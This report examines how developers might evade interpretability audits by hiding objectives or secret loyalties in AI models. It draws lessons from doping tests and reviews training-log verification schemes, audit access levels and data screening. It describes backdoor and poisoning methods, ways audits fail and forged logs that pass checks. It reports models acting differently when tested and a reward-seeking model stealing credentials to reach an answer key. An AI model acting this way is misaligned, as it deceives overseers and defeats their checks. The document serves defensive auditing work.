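# Can developers evade interpretability audits by diluting or disguising training?

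## Hidden objectives, the people who might plant them, and the comparison with doping

In an interpretability audit, an auditor examines the numbers an AI model computes while it processes text to look for a hidden objective. A hidden objective is a goal or behaviour that someone trained into the model and concealed from its users and auditors. Whoever planted it has a reason to defeat the audit, and might try to do so by making the concealed training a very small part of the whole or by making it look like ordinary training.

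Sports authorities have faced a similar problem for decades. Some athletes who dope keep their doses small or choose products that leave the usual measurements unchanged, and the tests used to catch them have a published record of successes and failures. That record can help auditors of AI models, but only partly, because models differ from athletes' bodies in ways that mostly make evasion easier.

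### How training works

The language models behind chatbots are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and a large model has billions of weights. When a user types a question, the software turns the text into numbers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives with its weights and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, while the activations are computed anew for each text.

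Developers train a model's weights rather than writing them by hand, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages. In pre-training, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of data. They may give it examples of good answers, or reward it for answers that people or an automatic check rate highly. Throughout training, they save copies of the weights, called checkpoints.

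A hidden objective can enter a model during pre-training or fine-tuning, and it leaves no line of code for a reviewer to find. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, contrast this with conventional software, where security tools can flag a changed instruction. In a model, the change is in weights that also hold everything else the model has learned. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. An activation-based audit needs white-box access, which adds the weights and activations.

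### Why good behaviour in tests is weak evidence

A test may never include the condition that activates a hidden objective. To show this in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, a family of openly available models, to encourage extreme acts in favour of one politician when the user already held certain views, and to behave as ordinary assistants otherwise. The models encouraged such acts in about 70% of new conversations that met the condition, and in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that did not.

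The two researchers then tested the models as an auditor would, with five black-box techniques. The techniques found nothing when the questions assumed only that models can have hidden objectives, when they assumed a secret loyalty, or even when the auditor knew the condition that triggered it. Knowing the politician's name helped a little. The best result on any of the three models was then 17%, or five attempts out of 30, from asking the model directly. Without the name, an automated auditing program also could not reliably tell the trained models from untouched ones.

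Models can also recognise tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that this has become more common, and UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that models can, when prompted, reliably tell alignment evaluations from harmless material taken from real use. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes an analysis by the AI company Anthropic of a model that almost never misbehaved in evaluations. When researchers suppressed the activations linked to recognising a test, the model misbehaved more. Such studies give limited insight into the mechanism, as the paper points out, but the result is a good reason to examine activations, because the model's answers alone had shown almost no misbehaviour.

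A third difficulty is that different motives can produce the same conduct. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) illustrates this with King Lear, who judged his daughters by their professions of love. They knew this, and two of them told him what he wanted to hear. Anthropic's researchers trained a model to seek high scores from the program that grades answers during training, and to deny doing so. They then had teams that did not know what was wrong investigate the model. Anthropic calls this search for the objective underlying the behaviour an "alignment audit".

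More recent evidence comes from a much more capable model. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, trained a large Anthropic model, "Hacker-Opus", on 80 sets of tasks that they knew it could cheat on. In simulated security exercises, it stole credentials and attacked third parties' systems to get an answer key, but it looked well aligned in evaluations with no clear grader and no high-scoring way to misbehave. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, cite it as a case in which standard alignment evaluations failed to distinguish a deliberately misaligned model from production models. Those evaluations failed even though nobody had trained Hacker-Opus to conceal anything, which makes it a milder problem than a planted objective. Similarly, after Anthropic's models broke into real systems during security tests in 2026,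 the company acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment that severe.

### Secret loyalties

A secret loyalty is a hidden objective that serves a particular person, company or state, whom researchers call the principal. The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a model as having one when its outputs or actions advance the principal's interests and nobody has disclosed this to operators, auditors or users. The lack of disclosure is essential because people cannot respond to a preference they do not know about. If a company states in its published rules that its model will favour the company's own products, customers and regulators can object or go elsewhere.

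Most earlier research dealt with backdoors, in which a fixed trigger, such as a code word, sets off a fixed response. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that someone who plants a backdoor decides in advance what the model will do, while someone who plants a fully developed secret loyalty supplies only a goal and leaves the model to work out how to serve it. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* arranges the many cases in between on two scales, according to how many situations activate the loyalty and how freely the model chooses its actions. Lamerton and Roger's models are near the low end of both.

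A broad loyalty might be easier for an auditor to find than a narrow one. A model that keeps weighing whether to act for its principal has to represent that principal and the risk of discovery, and those representations may show in the activations even when the model doesn't act. Teaching a goal that holds across many situations also probably takes more data than teaching a trigger. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* makes both arguments, though it treats the amount of data as an open question.

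The list of plausible principals is also short. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates about 25 high-priority names, mainly senior officials and AI executives, or 500 to 2,000 if the list includes every technical insider with access to training systems. An auditor can test for loyalty to each person in turn, which is impossible with arbitrary triggers. These tests may still miss a hidden loyalty, since most of Lamerton and Roger's attempts failed even when they had the right name.

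### Three suspects

An audit depends more on what a suspect controls than on who the suspect is. A foreign government, for example, can recruit an employee, break into a company's network or plant text on the public internet, and each method gives the auditor a different problem.

| | Company leadership | An insider | An outsider who poisons public data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | All of it | The datasets within the person's reach | Public text, with no say over what the company keeps |
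| Weights | Can alter or replace any checkpoint | Can alter some | No access |
| Training records | Can edit or withhold them | Can edit some | No access |
| Choice of auditor | Yes, if the audit is voluntary | No | No |

Company leadership is the hardest case. Banerjee and Aarne write that senior executives can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need, and may also influence the company's internal reviews. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* adds that executives can use versions of a model without the usual refusals, and that they will be among the last people whose jobs AI takes over. Banerjee and Aarne cite Volkswagen as one precedent. The carmaker installed software that detected official emissions tests and cut emissions only while a test was running, so the regulators' instruments worked but measured a car that was behaving differently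 from the same car on the road.

Most fine-tuning data comes from private sources, so tampering with it generally requires an insider, who can study the company's filters first. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies check this data less strictly than text from the internet because they expect attacks to come from outside. But an insider controls only one part of the process. Colleagues may train the model further and weaken or erase the hidden objective, and they keep logs and checkpoints that the insider may be unable to access. An auditor who gets those records from several people has a fair chance of finding a discrepancy.

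The outsider has the least control. Anyone can put text on a public website, but an outsider cannot be sure that it will survive the company's filtering or have the intended effect. Still, Banerjee and Aarne describe a real case in which a security researcher placed text in public code repositories in 2025 and so gave users a way around the safeguards of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. They also cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of very different sizes.

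That experiment matters for how auditors measure a dose, the amount of concealed training data. They can state it as a number of examples or as a share of all the data. If 250 documents are enough in both a small collection and a huge one, then even a tiny share can be enough. Diluting the concealed data with more ordinary data lowers its share but doesn't change the number of concealed examples.

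### The case of Grok

In July 2025, Grok 4, a widely used chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, showed something close to loyalty when it began looking up Musk's opinions before answering some contested political questions. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) credits the data scientist Jeremy Howard with documenting this first. In one answer about Israel and Palestine, 54 of the 64 citations referred to Musk's views.

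The software developer Simon Willison tried it too, asking the chatbot which side it supported and demanding a one-word answer (Willison, 2025, *Grok*). Grok's displayed reasoning included a search for Musk's posts on the subject, and it answered "Israel". Willison found no instruction to search for Musk's posts in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation. The prompt called for sources representing all parties. When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok produced a long reply with a table of arguments for each side. When another user tried it, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine".

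Willison guessed that Grok, when asked for its own opinion, drew on the fact that Musk owns the company that built it. xAI gave much the same explanation a few days later. It added a line to the system prompt telling Grok not to rely on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI, and The Decoder (2025) reported that the company also promised to fix the underlying model.

The episode shows that a deployed model can defer to one named person without a written instruction to do so, but not that anyone intended this. The effect of the word "you" fits xAI's account fairly well, but deliberate training could have produced the same searches, and xAI has the most to lose from that explanation. Records of the training data could help decide between the two explanations, but more conversations with Grok would not. The behaviour was also poorly hidden, since Grok displayed its searches and users noticed within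 days. The change to the system prompt points to another problem for audits that rely on a model's answers, because an instruction can suppress a behaviour without changing the weights that produced it.

### Four ways for an audit to fail

Suppose that a model has a hidden objective and the auditor reports nothing. The trace may have been too weak to see. A trace is any measurable difference that the concealed training leaves in weights, activations or output probabilities. Lamerton and Roger measured one such difference on ordinary conversations, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model and the trained one:

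KL = Σ P(v) × ln [ P(v) / Q(v) ]

Here v runs over all possible next words, P(v) is the probability that the original model gives to each, and Q(v) is the probability that the trained model gives. The researchers averaged the result over every position in the answers. Zero would mean that the two models gave identical probabilities, and every average was below 0.006. Words that the original model would have produced were therefore on average at most about 0.6% less probable in the trained one. Such a small difference gives an auditor little evidence, but the measure covers only outputs on ordinary text. Activations, and outputs on text closer to the hidden condition, could differ more.

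The training data may also have looked harmless. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes the Phantom Transfer experiment, in which researchers removed every overt reference to the United Kingdom from a set of training examples. Models trained on the remaining data still favoured the United Kingdom. Another model, asked to screen the examples, could not filter out the attack even when told exactly how it worked, and the researchers could not identify what carried the preference. The trained models picked up a sentiment, which they showed by, for example, naming the United Kingdom as a favourite country. It is unknown whether a model could pick up a plan of action in the same way.

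The auditor may also have examined the wrong thing. Banerjee and Aarne worry about model swaps, in which an attacker trains a compromised version separately and substitutes it for the legitimate one. A company's leadership could instead give the auditor a clean model while customers use another, or supply a training record with entries missing. Better methods of reading activations don't help here, because the model the auditor receives has nothing wrong with it.

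Finally, the reference model may already have the objective. Many audits compare a suspect model with an earlier or supposedly clean version, which can reveal only what changed. Such a comparison would miss an objective that both models learned from poisoned web text during pre-training. AI systems also now help to build their successors, so a model with a hidden loyalty could pass it on. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI agents generate and filter pre-training data and write more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase. If a loyalty were passed on this way, the earlier model would be a poor baseline for auditing the later one.

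Company leadership can cause all four of these failures, and an outsider can cause all but the substitution of a model or its records.

### What doping tests measure

The sensitivity of any such test is the share of real cases it catches, and its false-alarm rate is the share of clean cases it wrongly flags. Moving a given test's threshold to catch more cheats also flags more innocent people, so a sensitivity figure means little without the false-alarm rate.

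Anti-doping laboratories use direct tests, which look for the banned substance itself, for instance in urine, and indirect tests, which look for its effects on the body. The best-known indirect test is the Athlete Biological Passport, which sports authorities introduced in 2009. It compares an athlete's blood and urine values with that athlete's own history. A drug may disappear from the body long before its effects do. *Future opportunities for the Athlete Biological Passport* names the short detection window for some substances as the main remaining weakness of direct tests.

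A Dutch and Belgian trial applied both kinds to erythropoietin (EPO), a hormone that raises the number of red blood cells. Heuberger, van Eenoo and colleagues (2019) gave 48 trained cyclists either EPO or a placebo over eight weeks (*Sensitivity and specificity of detection methods for erythropoietin doping in cyclists*). The laboratory did not know which cyclists had received EPO.

| Test | Sensitivity | False alarms at first screening |
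|---|---|---|
| Direct urine test now in routine use | 63.8% of samples | 4.3% |
| Older direct urine test | 58.6% of samples | 6% |

The direct tests worked well for a few days after an injection and poorly at other times. The researchers did not have access to the official passport software, so they built an imitation, which picked out 21 of the 23 cyclists on EPO (91.3%). Comparing these results overstates the indirect method's advantage, because the urine figures are for single samples, while the passport figure is for cyclists over a series of samples and includes profiles that the evaluators called only suspicious.

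A second analysis with the routine urine test cleared all seven false alarms from the first screening without losing any true cases. This step matters because laboratories test so many samples. Between 2012 and 2017, they tested 200,451 urine samples for EPO and related drugs and reported 305 positives. If every sample had been clean, a first screening with a false-alarm rate of 4.3% would have flagged about 8,600 of them.

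Indirect tests are less reliable at distinguishing doping from natural variation. Before the passport, authorities applied the same upper limits to everyone, such as a haematocrit (the share of blood volume that red cells occupy) of 50% for men. *Athlete biological passport* (Dragčević, Pandžić Jakšić and Jakšić, 2024) cites research in which about 10% of elite male rowers naturally had values above 51%. A fixed limit could therefore flag clean athletes and miss those who adjusted their doping to stay just below it.

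### How far the comparison goes

The AI counterpart of a direct doping test is to search for the objective itself, for example in suspicious training data or in activations that single out a particular principal. This works best when the auditor knows what to look for. Doping laboratories have the same difficulty, because they need reference samples to detect some drugs, and *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports* notes that these are not always available. The counterpart of an indirect test is to compare the model with its own past. The auditor does not need to know who the principal is, but legitimate training also changes the model, much as a stay at high altitude changes an athlete's blood.

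The comparison with doping is strong for small doses. Dragčević and colleagues warn that the passport becomes worse at detecting very small amounts when its limits are wide enough to allow for illness and other natural changes. An auditor who tolerates a lot of ordinary change between two versions of a model will likewise miss small planted changes. The case for personal baselines also carries over, since models differ from one another at least as much as rowers do, and a limit that suits one model may be useless for another.

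People in sport have also long studied drug tests in order to beat them. In the BALCO scandal of the early 2000s, a company supplied athletes with products that did not change the hormone ratio laboratories were checking. People will study published audit methods for the same purpose, and a detection rate measured on models whose makers were not trying to evade detection may not hold for models whose makers are.

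The weak point of the comparison is that the developer controls what is being tested. A developer builds the model and can make any number of copies, including a clean one to keep for inspection, while an athlete has only one body and did not design it. Other people also hold the athlete's past test values. Trained officials collect the samples, and laboratories can store a second portion for up to ten years. The records of a model's past are checkpoints and logs on the developer's own computers, where the developer can delete or rewrite them.

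A hidden objective also doesn't have to produce an effect all the time. An athlete takes EPO to raise the amount of oxygen in the blood, and that increase is also the evidence of doping. By contrast, the loyalty in Lamerton and Roger's models barely changed what they wrote in ordinary conversations.

Copying does give auditors one advantage over doping testers. Heuberger and colleagues needed ethics approval, 48 volunteers and eight weeks of injections to learn how often their tests failed. An auditor with a genuine copy of a model can repeat a measurement thousands of times and plant known objectives in further copies to see which ones the audit finds.

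## Agree access and secure a genuine model, reference and training record

An auditor first needs the right model and a true record of how the developer trained it. Two Russian doping scandals show how this step can fail. In both, the laboratory chemistry was sound, and the fraud lay in the handling of samples and data.

### Swapped urine and altered data

During the 2014 Winter Games in Sochi, Russian officials secretly swapped athletes' urine samples for clean urine. *Detection of sample swapping in anti-doping investigations using machine learning* (Rahman, Piper and colleagues, March 2026) describes the case of Nikolay Polukhin, a Russian Paralympic skier and biathlete. A DNA test showed that the urine in his sample bottle was his own, but investigators found signs of tampering on the bottle. He had reused an earlier, clean sample, and he lost a gold medal and two silvers.

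An athlete who substitutes another person's urine risks detection, because its values will not match the athlete's biological passport. Their own clean urine, saved from earlier, is a safer substitute because it matches well. A developer can similarly submit an earlier, clean checkpoint of the same model, which will resemble the deployed model in almost every respect.

The other scandal concerned data. In January 2019, the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) copied the database of the Moscow anti-doping laboratory. Its investigators compared this with an older copy from a whistleblower and found that someone had removed hundreds of suspected positive results and deleted or altered the underlying files. They could prove this only because the laboratory had no access to the older copy.

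Testers used to discover reused urine by chance, usually when one laboratory analysed both samples within a short time. Rahman and colleagues built a program to search for it in 67,651 steroid profiles from 2021 to 2023, each listing the concentrations of several natural steroids and the ratios between them. Two measurements of the same urine should agree almost exactly, while an athlete's values vary from one sample to the next.

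Rahman and colleagues trained a small neural network on 110,306 pairs of profiles. Half were near-copies, made by changing each value by up to 15% to imitate measurement error, and half came from different athletes. They also tried the network on more than 500 samples that a laboratory had analysed twice, and found it more accurate than the simpler methods they compared it with. But telling two athletes apart is easier than telling an athlete's reused urine from the same athlete's next honest sample, and the training pairs did not include that harder comparison.

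If a developer presents a model as new but its weights are identical to those of an earlier checkpoint, the auditor has probably received the wrong file, because further training always changes some weights. To detect this, the auditor needs a record of the earlier checkpoint that the developer could not have changed since it was made.

### What to obtain before measuring

An activation-based audit depends on five things, and each missing item rules out part of the work.

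| Item | What becomes impossible without it |
|---|---|
| Deployed weights | Reading the activations of the model that customers use |
| Trusted reference model | Separating what the suspect training changed from what the model had already learned |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Dating a change, or re-running part of the training to test the record |
| Training data | Searching for concealed examples, or re-running any of the training |
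| Training logs | Establishing which data the developer used at each step, and whether a training run is missing |

The auditor has to specify which weights the audit covers, because a hidden objective could be in any of the developer's models. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that a developer has many models at any time, including cheaper and more capable versions, unreleased ones, and versions for a single company or government agency.

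Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors develop statistical signatures to confirm that the model they examined is the one in use. An auditor might send the same prompts to the inspected copy and the public service and compare their next-word probabilities. This would expose a crude substitution but could easily miss a model as close to the original as Lamerton and Roger's models were.

A stricter check uses a hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. If the auditor computes the hash of the weights on the machines that serve customers and it matches the hash of the inspected copy, the weights are the same. But the developer runs those machines and could falsify the result.

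Auditors can also use hashes to detect when a result may have expired. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit certificate should name the model version it covers and lapse after a material change. A new hash does not prove that a change is material, but it gives the auditor a reason to ask whether it is.

The choice of reference model depends on who is suspected. If an insider could reach only the fine-tuning data, the auditor can use the model as it stood after pre-training. The auditor can't trust that model if an outsider may have poisoned the web text it was trained on. If company leadership is the suspect, the auditor needs a reference kept by someone outside the company, or at least one whose hash an outsider recorded when the model was saved.

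Auditors can also use logs to find training that the developer never mentioned. Brundage and colleagues recommend compute accounting, in which the auditor compares the computing power a company used with the work it has declared. A large unexplained amount suggests an undisclosed training run. But fine-tuning on a small dataset needs comparatively little computing power, so the auditor may be unable to tell it from ordinary gaps in the accounts.

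### How to make a training record hard to forge

Anyone can write a plausible log after the event. A trustworthy one requires the developer to fix the evidence before learning which parts the auditor will check. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, describe a method for doing this, and with one addition that they recommend it runs as follows:

1. Before training, the developer writes down the dataset, the model's design, the settings and the training procedure, and places this description in a record that nobody can edit unnoticed.
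2. The developer divides the training into short segments. For each one, it saves the weights at the start and end, the order of the data, and the optimiser state, which is the information the training algorithm carries over from earlier steps.
3. The developer hashes these files, combines the hashes into a single one, and publishes it. This is a cryptographic commitment. It keeps the files secret, but the developer can no longer replace them without producing a different hash.
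4. Each new entry in the log includes the hash of the entry before it. Changing an old entry would therefore break the chain at that point.
5. Once the developer has committed to the whole run, a random draw that nobody could have predicted selects some of the segments.
6. The auditor loads the starting weights of each selected segment, repeats the training on the recorded data, and compares the result with the recorded end weights.
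7. The auditor checks that each segment ends where the next begins, and that the last one ends at the deployed model.

The added last step stops a developer from committing to an honest training run and then submitting a model from a different one. The timing in step 5 also matters because a developer who knows the draws are over can fake the rest without risk.

The chance of catching a forgery follows from simple probability. Suppose the developer has faked a share s of the segments and the auditor re-runs k of them. Each draw lands on an honest segment with a probability of at most 1 − s, so:

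Probability that the forged record passes ≤ (1 − s)^k

Nguyen and colleagues tested this on small neural networks with ten draws each. When a tenth of the run was fake, between 31% and 49% of forgeries passed, compared with the formula's maximum of 35%. Each figure comes from only 45 runs, so some of that spread is chance. Solving the formula for k gives the number of segments an auditor must re-run to have a 95% chance of catching the forgery.

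| Share of segments faked | Segments to re-run |
|---|---|
| 30% | 9 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The small shares matter most here, because a developer might need only a few steps of a long training run to plant a hidden objective. In the SciCheck experiments, the chance of catching a single altered segment was between 1.5% and 12%. Replay is good at showing that a developer did most of the training it claims, but much worse at ruling out one brief intervention.

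Re-running a segment also rarely gives exactly the same weights, because chips add numbers in slightly different orders and the rounding errors build up. The auditor has to tolerate some difference, so a forgery can pass if the tolerance is too generous. Nguyen and colleagues report one segment in which only 35 of 50 steps were genuine. It passed because its error score of 0.58 was below the limit of 0.65 for that network.

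Examining only summary statistics, such as the size of each adjustment to the weights, would take less work. Nguyen and colleagues tried three detectors of this kind on forged runs that reused statistics from genuine training. The detectors rated a forged run as more suspicious than an honest one at most 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The reused statistics looked normal because they came from genuine training. A separate test for repeated stretches also failed because the forgeries included a little random variation.

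Researchers have shown that a dishonest trainer could forge the logs of earlier replay schemes with less work than honest training requires. In response, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) made two main changes in *OVIG*. The trainer must commit to the final model and the evidence before the random draw, and the checkers compare gradients instead of weights. A gradient is the set of adjustments the training algorithm calculates, one for each weight. Later steps in the algorithm can shrink these adjustments, so tampering may be obvious in the gradients but barely visible in the weights. The team also looks at the whole spread of differences, because an average can hide a large change to a few weights.

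The researchers measured how much gradients differ between honest runs on different chips and used those differences to set the check's limits. No attack they tried both passed the check and achieved its aim, including one designed with full knowledge of the limits. Each of three older methods failed at least once. The check added 14.3% to the computation.

OVIG was built for a customer who pays a contractor to train a model and wants to check that the contractor followed the customer's specification. Company leadership can therefore plant a hidden objective by writing it into the specification, and the contractor will pass every check by following it. Su and colleagues also exclude attacks on the optimiser state and assume that most checkers are honest.

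### Training witnesses

In *Training Witnesses* (September 2026), Liu and Sharma proposed a system that does the same job on language models with up to about two billion parameters (mostly weights). SciCheck's networks had at most 500,000. Liu and Sharma wanted to let scientists trust one another's results, but an auditor could use the system too.

A program runs alongside training and writes a signed entry, or witness, for every update to the weights. Each entry contains hashes of the data and the optimiser state, a compact summary of the weights before and after the update, and a link to the previous entry. The program uses each signing key once and then derives a new one, which makes it hard to sign a false entry later. It then re-runs about 1% of the updates, which it selects using a hash of each completed entry, so the trainer cannot cheat only on updates that will escape the check.

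What a verifier can establish depends on how much the developer discloses.

| Disclosure | What the verifier can establish |
|---|---|
| Open training: data, procedure, settings and weights | Which data the developer used, and whether it secretly added or withheld any |
| Open weights: the finished model and the data for testing it | Whether the training data included particular text that the verifier already has |
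| Access to answers only | Nothing about training |

The open-weight setting suits a researcher who wants to know whether a model has seen the questions in a test. It is much less useful for detecting a hidden objective, because the auditor would already need to have the concealed examples. The system also matches only exact wording, so it would miss a paraphrase. An auditor therefore needs the open-training setting, though the developer could disclose the data to the auditor alone, under a confidentiality agreement.

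The added time and memory are moderate. For a model with 2.02 billion parameters on two chips, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The verifier can check the record as it arrives without storing it all. Methods that prove every step cryptographically give stronger guarantees, but Liu and Sharma consider them too slow for models of this size.

In their experiments, the system detected tampering with the training data almost every time once the amount was large enough to poison a model. But they spread the tampering evenly over the run, and the chance of detection depends on how many updates the tampering affects. If 250 undeclared documents each fell in a different update, replaying 1% of updates would catch at least one with probability 1 − 0.99^250, or about 92%. If they all fell within ten updates, the probability would be about 10%. An auditor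 who suspects a brief intervention should ask for a higher replay rate.

The system has other gaps. The program that signs the entries runs on the trainer's own computers. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the trainer can neither alter nor imitate the program. That may be reasonable for a university laboratory, but it is a lot to assume about a large AI company whose leaders are under suspicion. The system covers only the training steps, so the auditor still has to check how the developer prepared the data and which model it deployed. Nobody has yet shown that the system works on the largest models.

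Even a perfect witness would certify only that the developer trained the model on the recorded data. If leadership planted concealed examples in the official dataset, or the developer unknowingly collected poisoned text from the web, every hash would still match and every replay would succeed. The system is most useful against an insider who changes the data or weights during training without changing the record. In the other two cases, it still ensures that the auditor receives the data containing the concealed examples, so a search might find them.

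### Four levels of assurance

The type of audit determines how much of this an auditor can demand. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in the access they require and in how far the auditor trusts the developer.

| Level | Access to the model and its training | Trust in the developer | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Answers and output probabilities from several versions, and a few internal documents | Takes most statements at face value | Possible already |
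| AAL-2, moderate | Partial access to internals, samples of logs, and subsets of the training data | Assumes no active deception | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Full white-box access to all models, the training data, and detailed logs with cryptographic proof of origin | Expects some concealment, but assumes that the monitoring works | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs throughout, checks on the hardware, and inspections at short notice | Assumes a determined and well-funded cheat | Possibly late 2027 |

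The dates for the two highest levels depended on large investments beginning soon. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. They stress that these figures are very rough.

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. A company that fears an insider has planted a hidden objective wants the auditor to succeed, and can volunteer weights and records well beyond what AAL-2 requires. If the suspect is the company's leadership, however, AAL-2 assumes the good faith that is in doubt. AAL-3 would detect most concealment, but only AAL-4 assumes from the start that the developer is trying to deceive the auditor.

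AAL-4 also borrows from arms control. It calls for several independent teams of auditors, surprise visits, and destructive tests on samples of the hardware to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues intended it for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China. A secret loyalty planted by the people who run a company is the kind of deception AAL-4 is meant to find, though such measures may seem excessive for one company's chatbot.

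### What current rules secure

No rule yet gives outside auditors the five items by default. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers: internal controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to oversee everyone else.

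The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's company, which appears in later reports as SpaceX. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they agreed in December to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have the board committee meet by then.

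The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. The published accounts also mention no right to see weights, training data or logs. An auditor could meet the accord's description by reviewing a company's procedures without examining a model, so auditors should settle access in the contract while they can still refuse the job.

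The companies also hire their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues warn that this has caused recurring problems in other industries, because an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. They want other ways of paying for audits, and at AAL-3 they require the money to come from someone other than the company.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary too, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, with exceptions, for instance when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when the company cannot find a suitable evaluator. These evaluations cover the risks of a model as it stands and do not by themselves give an outsider custody of the checkpoints and data needed to trace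 where a hidden objective came from.

### Objections about secrecy and security

Developers have serious reasons to refuse access. The weights of a leading model are worth a great deal to a competitor or a foreign government, and each additional person with access to them increases the risk of theft. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two leading AI companies have had research secrets stolen. Privacy law can restrict who sees the training data, and export controls can bar some foreign nationals from seeing certain information. An auditor who works for several companies might also carry one company's ideas to another.

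Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, prospective buyers and the specialists they hire to test their security. Auditors can work in the developer's building, or on devices that the developer supplies and monitors, under contracts that make them liable for leaks. In mergers, "clean teams" examine confidential records and stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. An audit could likewise be split between one group that sees the training data and another that sees the weights.

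These arrangements address most of the concern about theft, since an auditor can read activations without taking away a copy of the weights. But they make the custody problem worse, because the developer controls the room, the network and perhaps the computer on which the audit runs. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments in which the developer cannot watch or influence the tests. Otherwise, a developer could learn what the auditor looks for and train the next model to pass.

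Secure enclaves might let an auditor test a model while keeping both the auditor's tests and the developer's weights private. These are sealed areas of a chip whose contents even the computer's owner should be unable to read. OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on Nvidia's H100 chips, but so far only with small systems that no customer uses. For now, an auditor of a full-sized model has to rely mainly on supervised work at the developer's premises.

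Brundage and colleagues say that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do when a client withholds records. They add that an independent body should settle disputes about what counts as a good reason. Without such a body, a developer could call every inconvenient request a security risk.

Secrecy is a much weaker objection to making commitments. A properly constructed hash reveals nothing useful about the data or weights it was computed from, so a developer can give an outsider hashes of its datasets and checkpoints during training and decide later what to disclose, and to whom. The developer must also keep the files, because a deleted checkpoint can't be recovered from its hash. If nobody lodged hashes during training, an auditor who arrives afterwards can still examine the model but has to take the developer's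 word for its history.

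## Inspect the training data

An auditor who has the training data can search it for the concealed examples. Finding them is strong evidence because they show what someone tried to train into the model, and often on whose behalf, whereas an odd measurement in the finished model still needs an explanation. But the search covers only the data that the developer disclosed, so it is much less useful without proof that nothing is missing.

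### How a screener works

A large dataset has far too many examples for people to read. The auditor therefore uses a language model as a screener and keeps people for the last step:

1. The auditor divides the data into single examples, such as one conversation or one document.
2. The screener receives each example with the same instruction, and returns a score and a short reason.
3. A program sorts the examples by score and passes those above a threshold to a person.
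4. The person reads them and dismisses or confirms each one. After a confirmed case, the auditor searches the rest of the data for similar examples and asks who supplied them.

The auditor does not have to know the hidden objective in advance. Lamerton and Roger asked their screener only to rate how concerning each conversation was as training data, from 1 (completely fine) to 5 (very concerning). This general instruction works for any principal, but it also flags conversations that are unpleasant for unrelated reasons. An auditor who suspects a particular person or company could also run a narrower screen for examples that favour them.

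### What the screener flagged in diluted data

Lamerton and Roger used three models, with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, but tested dilution only on the 7-billion model. They added increasing amounts of data from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, so that the concealed examples made up 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the data. They kept the model's total exposure to the concealed examples roughly constant.

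Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, rated 100 random conversations from each mixture.

| Share of concealed examples | How often the loyalty activated | Conversations rated 5 | Concealed examples among them | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Dilution had little effect on the loyalty, since the differences in activation are within the range of chance, but it made the screener's warnings less reliable. Concealed examples made up 71% of the top-rated conversations when their share of the training data was highest, and only 33% when it was lowest. The number of false positives stayed the same while the number of real cases fell, as happens with any test when what it detects becomes rarer.

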